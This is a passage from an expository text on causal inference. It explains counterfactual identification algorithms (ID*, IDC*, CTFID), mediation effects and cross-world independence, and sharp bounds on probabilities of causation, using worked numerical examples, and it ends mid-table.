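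4. If there is only one c-component, check whether any variable appears with two different values, at least one of them in a setting. If so, fail. Otherwise combine the settings into one intervention and return the distribution under it.

The second algorithm, IDC*, handles conditional queries such as the one about the patient. It first checks that the evidence is possible, since otherwise the conditional probability is undefined. It then builds the counterfactual graph for the query and the evidence together, and converts evidence into settings, one piece at a time, where the two are equivalent. Seeing that a variable has some value is equivalent to setting it to that value if the graph has no open back-door path from the variable to the outcome. A back-door path is one that starts with an arrow into the variable. When IDC* can't convert any more evidence, it calls ID* on the joint probability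 of the outcome and the remaining evidence, and divides the result by the probability of that evidence.

In the patient's case, the only arrow into Z comes from D, which affects Y_x only through Z. IDC* can therefore treat Z = z as an intervention. With Z fixed, D no longer affects the outcome and can be removed from the query, which leaves P(y_{x,z} | x'). X = x' must remain as evidence because a two-headed arrow joins X to the outcome.

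ID* now takes the joint probability of y_{x,z} and x'. The graph has two c-components, {X, Y_{x,z}} and {W_x}, so

P(y_{x,z}, x') = sum over w of P(y_{z,w}, x') P(w_x).

The setting x drops out of the first factor because the first drug reaches Y only through W, which is already fixed at w. If we left x in place, it would conflict with the observed x', and ID* would fail unnecessarily. Tikka (2022) points out in *Identifying Counterfactual Queries with the R Package cfid* that the 2007 formal statement of ID* omits the removal of redundant settings, although Shpitser and Pearl carry it out in their worked example a year later.

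Neither factor has a conflict, so the answer is

P(y_x | x', z_d, d) = [sum over w of P(y, x' | do(z, w)) P(w | do(x))] / P(x').

The query spans three worlds, but each term on the right-hand side involves only one. The first term comes from an experiment that fixes Z and W and records the symptom and the dose the patient chooses. The second comes from an experiment that assigns the first drug and measures W. In this diagram, survey data would also be enough, because no unobserved variable confounds W or Z. The formula then becomes the sum over w of P(y | x', w, z) P(w | x), which is the hormone formula applied to people with Z = z.

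### The conflict criterion

Shpitser and Pearl also state exactly when ID* fails. Take the counterfactual graph of a query, restricted to the query's variables and their causes. All possible experiments together fail to identify the query if and only if the graph has a c-component S and a variable X for which X is a parent of some member of S, an intervention sets X to x, and one of the following also holds:

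- X is a parent of another member of S, and an intervention sets it to a different value x' there.
- S contains a variable derived from X, and its observed value is x'.

The two-drug query passes. The c-component {X, Y_x} contains an observed x', but the setting x is a parent only of W_x, which is in another c-component. The first condition rules out the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS). Its counterfactual graph has an arrow from the setting X = 1 to Y_1, an arrow from the setting X = 0 to Y_0, and a two-headed arrow between Y_1 and Y_0. This is the simplest graph that fails, and it is called the w-graph because of its shape. An experiment can measure Y_1 or Y_0, but the two outcomes share noise, so we can't multiply their separate distributions to get the joint one. Our two models of the trial, with a PNS of 0.3 and 0.6, already prove that experiments don't determine the PNS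 for a binary outcome. Whenever X is a direct cause of Y, experiments determine neither the joint distribution of Y_x and Y_x' nor that of Y_x and the actual Y.

The same problem can arise between two different outcomes. Suppose a treatment X and an unobserved trait both affect recovery Y and headaches Z. We want the share of patients who would recover if treated (Y_1) and would have a headache if untreated (Z_0). Y_1 and Z_0 are in the same c-component, but X has different values for the two.

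Shpitser and Pearl use two models built from coin flips to prove that experiments don't identify this share. The trait U is a fair coin flip, coded 0 or 1, and so is the treatment when nobody intervenes.

| | Model with X | Model without X |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery Y | U + X, modulo 2 | U |
| Headache Z | U + X, modulo 2 | U |

"Modulo 2" means that 1 + 1 counts as 0. In both models Y and Z are always equal, and each is 1 half the time, whether X is set to 0, set to 1 or left alone. Setting Y or Z can't distinguish the models either, since neither variable affects anything else, so the models agree on every experiment. They disagree when we compare Y under treatment with Z without it. In the model with X, Y_1 is U + 1 and Z_0 is U, so they always differ and the share we want is 0. In the model without X, both equal U and the share is 1/2.

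The construction extends to longer chains, where two-headed arrows link Y and Z through other observed variables W_1, ..., W_k. Each two-headed arrow is a separate fair coin that feeds the two variables at its ends, and each variable is the sum of its inputs modulo 2. In the sum of Y, Z and all the W's, every coin appears twice and cancels. In a single experiment, X also enters twice, once through Y and once through Z, so it cancels too and the total is even in both models. Across two worlds, X enters once as 1 and once as 0, so the total is always odd in the model with X and always even in the model without it. The proof doesn't depend on some results having probability zero in these models, since the models still disagree if we add a small chance that Y flips.

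To cover every other case in which ID* fails, Shpitser and Pearl show that certain changes to a diagram preserve non-identification. If experimental data don't determine a query about some variables, they don't determine the corresponding query about a new common effect of those variables. Under some technical conditions, a query that isn't identified in a detailed diagram also isn't identified in a coarser diagram that treats two variables as one. They conclude that ID* and IDC* are complete, meaning that when the algorithms fail, no other method could find a formula for the query in terms of experimental data.

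Shpitser and Pearl present the criterion as a reply to Philip Dawid, who argued in 2000 that statisticians should avoid counterfactuals because nobody can test them directly. They answer that experiments can determine some counterfactual probabilities but not others, and that we can only tell which by analysing counterfactuals. This answers a blanket rejection of counterfactuals, but it is less useful to someone who wants the PNS, which fails the test in every diagram where the treatment directly causes the outcome.

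### The number of treatment values

The completeness result seems to contradict the algebra at the start of this section. Survey A has the diagram X → Y with a two-headed arrow between X and Y. In the query P(Y_1 = 1, X = 0), X and Y_1 form one c-component. ID* fails because the intervention that sets the parent of Y_1 to 1 conflicts with the observed value X = 0 in that c-component. Yet subtraction gives the query's probability as 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15.

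The explanation is that the completeness proof considers all models with a given diagram, however many values their variables have. The two models that show a query is not identified can therefore have variables with any number of values, as in our three-dose example, where a = 0 in one model and a = 0.9 in the other. If we allow only binary treatments, no such pair remains and the subtraction works.

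Shpitser and Pearl's proof introduces the extra values when it merges variables, because the merged variable needs a separate value for every combination of the old ones. Two binary variables, for example, become one variable with four values. The criterion makes no exception for binary treatments, so it is worth trying the subtraction when the treatment is binary before accepting that ID* has failed. The subtraction doesn't help with the PNS, because the w-graph fails with two values as well.

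The same caution applies when only survey data are available. In their work on the effect of treatment on the treated, Shpitser and Pearl prove that survey data identify P(y_x | x') exactly when, in the diagram restricted to Y and its causes, no chain of two-headed arrows leads from X to one of its direct effects. They give a diagram in which survey data determine P(y | do(x)) but not P(y_x | x'). This can't happen with a binary treatment, because the subtraction formula then gives P(y_x | x') from P(y | do(x)). Here too, the proof that the query is not identified gives the treatment additional values, one for each pair of values of two earlier variables.

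### When only some experiments are available

ID* assumes that the results of every possible experiment are available, but no researcher has them all. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (Correa, Lee and Bareinboim, 2021) presents an algorithm, CTFID, that starts instead from a list of the surveys and experiments a researcher has. CTFID also handles nested counterfactuals by first rewriting them as ordinary ones.

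CTFID removes redundant settings, adds all the causes of each query variable in that variable's world, and rewrites each variable as a response to particular values of its parents. It then splits the result into factors, one for each c-component of the original diagram. A factor is inconsistent if the same variable has different values in two settings, or in a setting and an outcome. A consistent factor equals the distribution of the variables in its c-component when an experimenter fixes all the other variables. CTFID checks whether it can compute this distribution from the listed data.

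The algorithm is also complete. If it fails because the data don't determine a consistent factor, another experiment could supply that factor. If it fails because a factor is inconsistent, no further experiment of the ordinary kind will help, and the researcher needs a stronger assumption or has to settle for bounds. The criterion also treats the joint probability of Y_x and X = x' as inconsistent when X directly causes Y and shares an unobserved cause with it, so a binary treatment again requires the subtraction. *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data* (Bareinboim, 2026) describes an algorithm, CTFIDU+, for the case in which the data include some counterfactual distributions.

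A conditional query can be identified even when the joint probability in its numerator is not. In an example from Tikka, a job applicant's education X affects her work experience Z, and both affect a company's hiring decision Y. An unobserved factor also affects both education and experience. The applicant's actual education level was x'. The query is the probability that the company would have hired her if her education had been x, given that her experience would then have been z.

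The joint probability of these events is P(y_{x,z}) P(z_x, x'). The second factor is inconsistent because it combines the setting x with the observed x'. But it cancels in the conditional probability, which divides the joint probability by its sum over y. This leaves P(y_{x,z}), which in this diagram equals P(y | x, z), the hiring rate among applicants with education x and experience z. Correa and colleagues give a general procedure for finding such cancellations. If an unobserved factor also affected both education and the hiring decision, the conflict would involve the outcome and nothing would cancel.

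### Deriving the answer by hand

Researchers can also work out these formulas with a short set of rules, much as Pearl's earlier do-calculus lets them do for interventional distributions. Correa and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Graphical Models*, give three:

- Consistency: if X has the value x in some world, setting it to x there changes nothing.
- Independence: we can add or remove evidence that a suitable graph shows to be independent of the outcome, given the rest of the evidence.
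- Exclusion: we can add or remove a setting that has no directed path to the outcome.

Their first example has age Z affecting both treatment X and survival Y, with no unobserved common causes. To find P(y_x | x'), we divide the people who chose x' into age groups. Treatment can't change anyone's age, so by exclusion the groups are the same with and without the intervention. Within an age group, a person's choice carries no information about how she would fare under x, so by independence we can replace the evidence x' with x. Consistency then turns her outcome under x into an observed outcome. The result is

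P(y_x | x') = sum over z of P(y | z, x) P(z | x').

If three quarters of the untreated are old, and the survival rate among treated people is 0.5 for the old and 0.9 for the young, the survival rate of the untreated would have been 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.6 had they been treated. The formula holds for any number of treatment values.

Correa and Bareinboim prove that these rules and the ordinary laws of probability are enough to derive any query that is identified from the diagram and the available data. For the independence rule, they use a smaller graph that includes only the variables in question and their causes in each world. Building it takes time proportional to the number of worlds and the size of the diagram. Shpitser and Pearl's counterfactual graphs depend on the values in a query, so testing whether two counterfactual variables are independent for all values could require exponentially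 many graphs.

Tikka's R package cfid, the first software to implement ID* and IDC*, automates this check. The user enters a diagram, such as "X -> Z -> Y; X -> Y; X <-> Z" for the hiring example, and a query, and the package returns a formula or reports that the query is not identifiable. By default the formula uses experimental distributions, but the user can request one that needs only observational data, which for the hiring query is P(y | x, z). The package doesn't take into account how many values each variable has, so it would report that the survey A query, which we solved by subtraction, is not identifiable.

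### A wrong diagram

None of these methods tests the diagram. The assumptions are in the arrows that someone has left out, and one omitted arrow can change the verdict. Tikka adds an arrow from X to Y in the two-drug diagram, so that the first drug can also act directly on the symptom. The setting x is then no longer redundant in the factor that contains the observed x', and ID* fails. If the direct effect exists but the researcher leaves out its arrow, the algorithm instead returns the old formula, which may be wrong. (If the first drug came in only two doses, subtraction would again rescue the query, at the price of an additional experiment that sets X, Z and W together.)

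An unnecessary arrow does less harm than a missing one, because it can prevent the researcher from finding an answer but doesn't produce a false one. An arrow permits an influence without requiring one, so a formula that is valid with the arrow is also valid without it.

A missing arrow can cause a large error, as in Survey A. Suppose a researcher draws X → Y but forgets the two-headed arrow. IDC* then finds no connection between a person's choice and her outcome under treatment, so it discards the evidence that she chose no treatment. The answer becomes 0.6 using the trial, or 0.9 using the survey alone, when the correct figure is 0.3. In this case the researcher can detect the mistake by comparing the trial and the survey, which would have to agree if the diagram were right.

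The trial can also check the hormone diagram. Suppose non-takers had recovered at a rate of 0.4 whatever their hormone level. The hormone formula would then predict that 40% of them would recover with treatment, while the trial and the survey imply 30%. This mismatch would mean that the treatment also affects recovery other than through the hormone, or that people's reasons for choosing treatment directly affect the hormone. With three doses, the trial and the survey don't give an exact figure for each group, so a wrong diagram is harder to detect.

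## Queries about direct and indirect effects

In the hormone diagram, the drug works through a single channel. Most treatments work through several, and researchers often want to know how much of the effect goes through each. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, describes a drug that gives some patients a headache. These patients tend to take aspirin, which may affect the disease or change how well the drug works. The manufacturer is thinking of removing the side effect and wants to know whether the drug would still help.

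Let X be the drug, Z aspirin and Y recovery, with arrows X → Z → Y and X → Y. Aspirin is the mediator, meaning a variable through which the treatment affects the outcome. We can fill in some numbers that match our trial:

| | Share who take aspirin | Recovery if assigned aspirin | Recovery if assigned no aspirin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| No drug | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If nothing unobserved affects both aspirin use and recovery, the recovery rate is 0.6 with the drug (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3) and 0.3 without it.

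One way to isolate the direct effect is to fix everyone's aspirin intake. The drug then raises recovery by 0.4 if everyone takes aspirin and by nothing if nobody does. Pearl calls these controlled direct effects. They don't answer the manufacturer's question, because some patients would still take aspirin for other reasons. We need to know what would happen if each patient had the drug but took whatever aspirin she would have taken without it. This outcome is a nested counterfactual, written Y_{1,Z_0}, and it gives two definitions:

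- The natural direct effect is E[Y_{1,Z_0}] − E[Y_0]. The drug changes, and each patient's aspirin use stays as it would be without the drug.
- The natural indirect effect is E[Y_{0,Z_1}] − E[Y_0]. Nobody gets the drug, but each patient takes the aspirin she would have taken with it.

The same idea appears in discrimination law. Pearl quotes a US court that asked whether an employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same."

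### From a nested query to two experiments

Correa and Bareinboim remove the nesting in two steps. First, we sort patients by Z_0, the aspirin they would take without the drug. Second, within the group for which Z_0 = z, giving each patient her own Z_0 is the same as setting aspirin to z. Therefore

P(Y_{1,Z_0} = 1) = sum over z of P(Y_{1,z} = 1, Z_0 = z).

This holds in every structural causal model, and repeating the steps removes deeper nesting. But each term on the right still combines two worlds, since it concerns a patient's recovery with the drug and her aspirin use without it. To separate them, we have to assume that Y_{1,z} is independent of Z_0 for each z. This is **cross-world independence**, and it gives

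P(Y_{1,z} = 1, Z_0 = z) = P(Y_{1,z} = 1) P(Z_0 = z).

With x for the reference treatment and x' for the new one, the result is

E[Y_{x',Z_x}] = sum over z of E[Y | do(x', z)] P(z | do(x)).

The first factor comes from an experiment that assigns both the drug and aspirin, and the second from one that assigns only the drug. In a Markovian model, survey data are enough for both.

In our example the formula gives 0.7 × 0.25 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.4, so the natural direct effect is 0.1. Without the headaches, the drug would raise the recovery rate from 0.3 to 0.4, and the manufacturer would lose two thirds of the benefit.

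The natural indirect effect is 0, because aspirin does nothing for patients who don't take the drug. The natural direct and indirect effects add up to 0.1, but the total effect is 0.3. The other 0.2 arises because aspirin makes the drug work better, and neither the direct nor the indirect effect includes this interaction. Pearl proves that the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from drug to no drug. That reverse effect is E[Y_{1,Z_0}] − E[Y_1] = −0.2, so the total effect is 0.1 − (−0.2) = 0.3. The part of the benefit that goes through aspirin is therefore 0 or 0.2, depending on whether we start from untreated or treated patients. The two answers agree if the drug and aspirin don't interact.

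### When aspirin use and recovery share a cause

Cross-world independence can fail if something unobserved affects both the mediator and the outcome. Suppose a quarter of patients take aspirin with or without the drug, half take it only with the drug, and a quarter never take it. The following two models differ in how often each group would recover if assigned both the drug and aspirin. Under any other assignment of drug and aspirin, the recovery rate is 0.3 for all three groups in both models.

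| Aspirin use | Share | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| With or without the drug | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Only with the drug | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Never | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The average is 0.7 in both models, so the formula gives E[Y_{1,Z_0}] = 0.4 for both. This is correct for Model A. In Model B, a quarter of patients would take aspirin without the drug, and these patients respond best to the combination. The true value is therefore 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45, and the natural direct effect is 0.15.

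If a two-headed arrow connects Z and Y, the query fails the general conflict criterion because Y_{1,z} and Z_0 are in the same c-component but set the treatment to different values.

Measuring the shared cause can solve the problem. Pearl's general formula applies the calculation separately within each level of background variables W, which neither the treatment nor the mediator may affect, and averages the results. Suppose the patients in Model B who take aspirin either way are exactly those with chronic migraine. In an experiment that records migraine, these patients would recover at a rate of 0.9 with the drug and aspirin, and the formula would give 0.45.

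### The recanting witness

This solution isn't available when the drug itself causes the headaches. So far, the headaches have mattered only because they lead patients to take aspirin. Suppose they also disturb sleep, which slows recovery. Y_{1,Z_0} is then the outcome for a patient who sleeps as badly as she would with the drug but takes aspirin for the headache she would have had without the drug. Calculating it requires the joint distribution of her headaches with and without the drug. Experiments don't determine this distribution, for the same reason that they don't determine the PNS.

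*Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, 2005) covers effects in which only some of the arrows in the diagram transmit the change in treatment. Along the other arrows, each variable receives the value its parent would have had under the reference treatment. In the natural direct effect, for example, only the arrow X → Y transmits the change. Some variables respond to the change and transmit their new value along one path to the outcome but their reference value along another. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl call such a variable a recanting witness, after a witness who changes her story.

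A variable R is a recanting witness if a change in the treatment reaches R, then continues to the outcome along one path from R but is blocked along another. Avin and colleagues prove that experiments can't identify a path-specific effect when the diagram has a recanting witness. When it has none, experiments identify the effect in every Markovian model.

AZT, a harsh drug for AIDS, can cause pneumonia, which doctors treat with antibiotics, and headaches, for which patients take painkillers. Everything except the headaches affects survival directly. We might ask how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without it. Interventional data can't answer this question because pneumonia is a "recanting witness", meaning that it affects survival both directly and through antibiotics. The data can answer the same question about painkillers, because headaches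 affect survival only through painkillers. We can take the survival rate with AZT at each level of headache and average these rates over the distribution of headaches patients would have without AZT.

The proof that a recanting witness prevents identification uses two small Markovian models. A treatment affects R, which affects Y both directly and through V. V copies R, and Y is 1 if R, V or a fair coin is 1. The treatment determines R as follows, with each row covering a third of the units:

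| First model: R untreated, R treated | Second model: R untreated, R treated |
|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

In both models, R is 1 for two thirds of untreated units and one third of treated ones, so the models agree on all experiments. Let V respond to the value R takes under treatment, and let Y respond directly to the value R takes without treatment. Y can then be 0 only if R is 0 both with and without treatment and the coin comes up 0. This never happens in the first model and happens for one sixth of units in the second, so the probability that Y is 1 is 1 in the first model and 5/6 in the second.

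### The dispute over cross-world independence

A shared cause can usually be detected in experiments. If sicker patients take more aspirin, for instance, those who choose aspirin will recover at a different rate from those who are assigned it. Model B has a shared cause that produces no such difference. In the drug arm of the trial, the patients who choose aspirin come from the first two groups and recover at a rate of (0.25 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6)/0.75 = 0.7, the same as patients assigned aspirin. Models A and B therefore give the same results in every experiment with the drug, aspirin and recovery.

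Whether we may rule out Model B depends on how we interpret a diagram without two-headed arrows. If it means that all noise variables are independent, as in a Markovian model, cross-world independence follows and the formula is correct. Robins and Richardson (2010), in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*, compare this interpretation with weaker ones, including Robins's earlier FFRCISTG model. The weaker models require Y_{x,z} to be independent of Z_x, where both have the same treatment x, but don't require Y_{x',z} to be independent of Z_x. They make the same predictions as the stronger model about every experiment on the variables in the diagram, but they don't identify the natural direct effect. Model B satisfies the weaker requirement but violates cross-world independence.

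Dawid's complaint about untestable counterfactuals applies here, and its factual basis is sound. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that randomisation can't enforce cross-world independence and that no data can falsify it. Robins and Richardson accept that the assumption is untestable with the original variables but doubt that the line between testable and untestable claims is so sharp. Many experiments are unethical or infeasible, and every experimental test assumes that the intervention changes only its target.

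One philosophical position favours independent noise. It holds that counterfactuals of different variables can be dependent only because of common causes, and that every common cause belongs in the diagram. On this view, a researcher who draws no two-headed arrow for Model B has drawn the wrong diagram. The position is coherent, but it doesn't help the researcher, who has no experiment that would reveal the missing arrow.

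Model B needs a coincidence, since 0.9 and 0.6 have to average to exactly the rate in the third group. If experiments find no confounding, it is reasonable to consider such a model less likely, but the data don't determine how much less likely. A real trial would also miss a small discrepancy.

### Splitting the treatment

Another approach is to suppose that the drug in Pearl's example has two ingredients, one that treats the disease and one that causes the headaches. Ordinary patients get both or neither, but the manufacturer could make a pill with only the first. The effect of this pill on recovery, compared with no pill, is a separable direct effect. A randomised trial could measure it because patients could actually take the pill.

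Robins and Richardson show that it is sometimes possible to calculate this effect before anyone makes the pill. The calculation needs three assumptions:

1. The headache ingredient affects recovery only through aspirin.
2. The healing ingredient doesn't affect aspirin use.
3. No unobserved cause links aspirin use and recovery, including among patients who take the new pill.

Patients on the new pill would then take aspirin as often as untreated patients do. For a given aspirin use, they would recover as often as patients on the original drug. Their recovery rate would therefore be 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.4. This is the same formula as before, but this derivation doesn't assume independence between incompatible worlds.

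The third assumption excludes Model B, so the difficulty remains after the split, but the assumption is now testable. The split turns a relation between two worlds into an ordinary correlation within one trial. In Model B, patients who took aspirin with the new pill would recover at a rate of 0.9, and the overall recovery rate in the trial would be 0.45 instead of 0.4.

How convincing this approach is depends on whether the components exist. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored* (2026) applies it to ACTIV-2, a trial of antibody treatments for COVID-19, and separates the antibodies' antiviral action from their other actions, such as effects on the immune system. Testing that split would require an antibody with one kind of action but not the other. Outside medicine, a split can be easy. In Bareinboim's example, an auditor changes a car's colour in traffic-camera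 footage without repainting the car. Robins and Richardson warn that for other treatments the required intervention may be far-fetched.

The approach also has trouble with recanting witnesses. If headaches slow recovery through poor sleep, the first assumption fails. The manufacturer could still use a trial of the new pill to decide whether to sell it, but the effect of removing the headache ingredient would combine better sleep with the loss of aspirin's benefit. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) argues that separable effects then can't be interpreted as mediation, and that attempts to repair them change the original question.

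### Changing the question or measuring more

Researchers who can't split the treatment can replace each patient's own Z_0 with a random draw from the distribution of Z_0. The effects defined this way, called interventional effects, don't need cross-world independence, because the draw is independent of the patient by design. When patients take the drug and their aspirin use is drawn this way, recovery is 0.4 in both Model A and Model B. In Model B, this differs from recovery under each patient's own Z_0, because the patients who benefit most from aspirin are no longer the ones who get it. Nabi and Benkeser (2026) add in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* that doctors would rarely carry out such a random regime.

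Their own proposal is to keep the original question and find a background variable, which they call a susceptibility marker, that shows what the mediator would be under the reference treatment. In one example, a vaccine trial, infection is the mediator and myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, is the outcome. The marker identifies people who would certainly become infected without the vaccine. Everyone else must remain uninfected whether vaccinated or not. We can then find the average outcome under vaccination, with infection as it would have been without the vaccine, by combining two ordinary quantities: the myocarditis rate in marked people if vaccinated and infected, and the rate in unmarked people if vaccinated and uninfected.

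Researchers can test some of these assumptions if they can observe the marker. A single infection in an unmarked person would refute them, as would an unvaccinated marked person who stayed healthy. Few real markers could predict infection this well, and Nabi and Benkeser don't claim that their conditions are plausible in most settings.

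## Computing bounds when the query is not identified

When data do not determine a query, they usually still limit it, as our trial limits the PNS to between 0.3 and 0.6. For any binary treatment and outcome, everyone whom treatment helps recovers with treatment and does not recover without it, and the share helped is at least as large as the average effect. Therefore

max[0, P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(Y_1 = 1), P(Y_0 = 0)].

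These bounds are sharp, meaning that every value in the interval is the PNS of some model that fits the data. Narrowing them requires more data or another assumption.

*The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) applies the bounds to a question courts face, whether an exposure caused a particular person's outcome. Suppose that in a clinical trial, 30% of headaches clear up with aspirin and 12% without it, and that Ann took aspirin and recovered. The PNS lies between 0.18 and 0.30, and dividing by 0.30 puts the probability that she needed the aspirin (the PN) between 0.6 and 1. The lower bound equals 1 − 1/RR, where RR is the relative risk, here 30/12 = 2.5. A relative risk above 2 therefore makes causation more likely than not, though causation may still be more likely than not when the relative risk is below 2, because the upper bound can exceed one half.

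This calculation treats Ann as a typical subject of the trial. But she chose to take aspirin, perhaps because her headache was unusually bad.

### Adding a survey

Survey data on people who choose their own treatment can correct for this. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) derived sharp bounds on the PNS from a trial and a survey of the same population. The PNS is at least the largest of the four lower limits below and at most the smallest of the four upper limits.

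| Limit | Formula | Survey A | Survey B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower | P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Lower | P(Y = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Lower | P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y = 1) | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| Upper | P(Y_1 = 1) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Upper | P(Y_0 = 0) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Upper | P(X = 1, Y = 1) + P(X = 0, Y = 0) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Upper | P(Y_1 = 1) − P(Y_0 = 1) + P(X = 1, Y = 0) + P(X = 0, Y = 1) | 0.55 | 0.50 |

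Survey A narrows the interval from 0.3–0.6 to 0.35–0.55, and survey B narrows it to 0.3–0.5.

We can check the result for survey A by bounding takers and non-takers separately. Takers recover at a rate of 0.9 with treatment and would recover at 0.2 without it, so the trial formula implies that treatment helps between 70% and 80% of them. Non-takers recover at 0.4 without treatment and would recover at 0.3 with it, so treatment would help between 0% and 30% of them. Each group is half the population, so averaging the bounds gives between 35% and 55% for the whole population.

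This check also explains the eight formulas. Each group's lower bound is either 0 or the average effect in that group, so combining the two options for takers with the two for non-takers gives four sums. The upper bounds give four more in the same way. Both groups can reach their bounds at once because the data do not tie the response types of takers to those of non-takers.

A survey raises the lower bound only if treatment has average effects of opposite sign on takers and non-takers. In survey A, treatment raises the takers' recovery rate by 0.7 and would lower the non-takers' by 0.1. In survey B, both effects are positive, so the lower bound stays at 0.3.

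For takers in survey A who recovered, the PN lies between 0.7/0.9 and 0.8/0.9, or about 0.78 and 0.89. Using the survey's relative risk, 0.9/0.4 = 2.25, would give a lower bound of 0.56. This is too low because it assumes that takers would have recovered untreated as often as non-takers do.

Survey data can sometimes narrow the bounds to a single value. Dawid and colleagues supplement the aspirin trial with a survey in which 12% of all people both decline aspirin and recover. According to the trial, 12% of the whole population would recover without aspirin. The people who decline it account for all of these recoveries, so no one who takes aspirin would have recovered without it, and the PN is exactly 1.

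Narrower intervals can also change a decision. Deja (2026), in *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation*, recounts an example from Mueller and co-authors about a scarce vaccine. A trial puts the share of people whom the vaccine would save between 20% and 57% for older patients and between 10% and 55% for younger ones, so it is unclear which group should get it first. Survey data can narrow these ranges to 20–40% and 40–55%, which favours the younger patients.

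It is worth checking that two sources are compatible before combining them. Suppose 70% of people in a survey took a treatment and 90% of those who took it recovered. Then at least 63% of the population would recover if everyone were treated. If a trial finds that only 60% recover with treatment, then, leaving sampling error aside, either the studies drew on different populations or the treatment works differently when people choose it.

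### Treating response types as unknowns

Tian and Pearl obtained their formulas using a method that Balke and Pearl had introduced for counterfactual queries in general. The method is to list the response types, treat their shares as unknowns, and find the smallest and largest values of the query that are consistent with the data.

With survey A there are eight unknowns, one for each response type among takers and one for each among non-takers. The data give six equations for shares of the population:

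- takers who recover: always + helped = 0.45
- takers who don't recover: harmed + never = 0.05
- non-takers who recover: always + harmed = 0.20
- non-takers who don't recover: helped + never = 0.30
- treated arm of the trial: always + helped, over both groups, = 0.60
- untreated arm of the trial: always + harmed, over both groups, = 0.30

No share may be negative. The PNS is the sum of the two "helped" shares. Because the equations and the query are all sums of unknowns, this is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly. The two extreme solutions are:

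| Share of population | Lowest PNS | Highest PNS |
|---|---|---|
| Takers: always recovers | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Takers: helped | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Takers: harmed | 0 | 0.05 |
| Takers: never recovers | 0.05 | 0 |
| Non-takers: always recovers | 0.15 | 0 |
| Non-takers: helped | 0 | 0.15 |
| Non-takers: harmed | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Non-takers: never recovers | 0.30 | 0.15 |

Each column is a model that fits both the trial and the survey. Mixing the columns in different proportions gives a model for every PNS value from 0.35 to 0.55, so the bounds are sharp.

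A linear program can also yield general formulas for the bounds. Every such program has a dual, a second linear program with the same optimal value. The dual's optimum lies at a corner of a region whose shape doesn't depend on the data. Each corner gives one formula, and the bound is the largest of their values for a lower bound or the smallest for an upper bound. Tian and Pearl used a computer program by Balke to list the corners.

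Balke and Pearl applied the method to trials in which some people ignore their assignment. A person can respond to the assignment in four ways and to the treatment in four ways, so the unknowns are the probabilities of the 16 combinations. The resulting bounds on the average effect hold no matter how the people who comply differ from those who don't.

### Why other diagrams lead to polynomials

Both of these programs use one set of unknown shares to describe everything that treatment and outcome have in common. Many diagrams instead contain several independent noise variables. The probability of a combination of their values is then a product of unknowns, such as P(u_1)P(u_2), which makes the program polynomial instead of linear.

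Polynomial programs are harder because a mixture of two valid solutions may not be valid. For example, suppose two coins always land heads in one model and always land tails in another. The coins are independent in each model but dependent in an equal mixture of the two, where they always match. The set of models with independent noise is therefore not convex, and a search can get stuck at a local optimum, a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Balke and Pearl warned that a local optimum of this kind gives false bounds.

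Another problem is that noise variables can take infinitely many values. Zhang, Tian and Bareinboim (2021) proved in *Partial Counterfactual Identification from Observational and Experimental Data* that if the observed variables have finitely many values, then for any structural causal model there is another with the same diagram and the same counterfactual distributions whose noise variables also have finitely many values. To find how many values a noise variable needs, we count the functions from parents to variable for each observed variable in its c-component, and multiply the counts.

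For survey A, treatment has no observed parents, so it has two possible functions. Recovery has four, and the 2 × 4 combinations are the eight unknowns above. In one of their diagrams, Z → X → Y, one noise variable affects Z and Y and another affects X and Y. Z, X and Y are all binary and belong to one c-component, so each noise variable needs 2 × 4 × 4 = 32 values.

Zhang and colleagues then proved that minimising and maximising the query over these finite models gives sharp bounds, for any diagram and any collection of surveys and experiments. However, the computation can take exponentially long. Zaffalon, Antonucci and colleagues showed in *Efficient Computation of Counterfactual Bounds* (2023) that causal inference of this kind is NP-hard even for diagrams with at most one path between any two variables, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

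Zaffalon and colleagues approximate the interval with a method that assumes the functions are known but the noise distribution is not. The method starts from a random noise distribution, adjusts the probabilities until the model fits the data, and then computes the query. It repeats this from many starting points. Every answer lies inside the true interval, so the range of answers can be too narrow but never too wide. Such a range may not be enough for someone who needs a guarantee that harm stays below some level. Zaffalon and colleagues also estimate how much of the true interval the range may miss.

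### Narrowing the interval with covariates

People's pre-treatment characteristics can narrow the bounds for the same reason the choice of treatment does. We compute an interval within each group, or stratum, then average the lower endpoints and the upper endpoints separately across strata.

In *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, Kuroki and Cai (2012) applied this to 192 patients from a breast cancer registry in northern Alberta. The "treatment" was a high rather than a low receptor level in the tumour, and the outcome was death, so the PNS is the share of patients who would die with a high level and survive with a low one. They assumed that nothing unobserved affects both receptor level and survival among patients diagnosed at the same stage.

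| Stage | Patients | Deaths, high level | Survivors, low level | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
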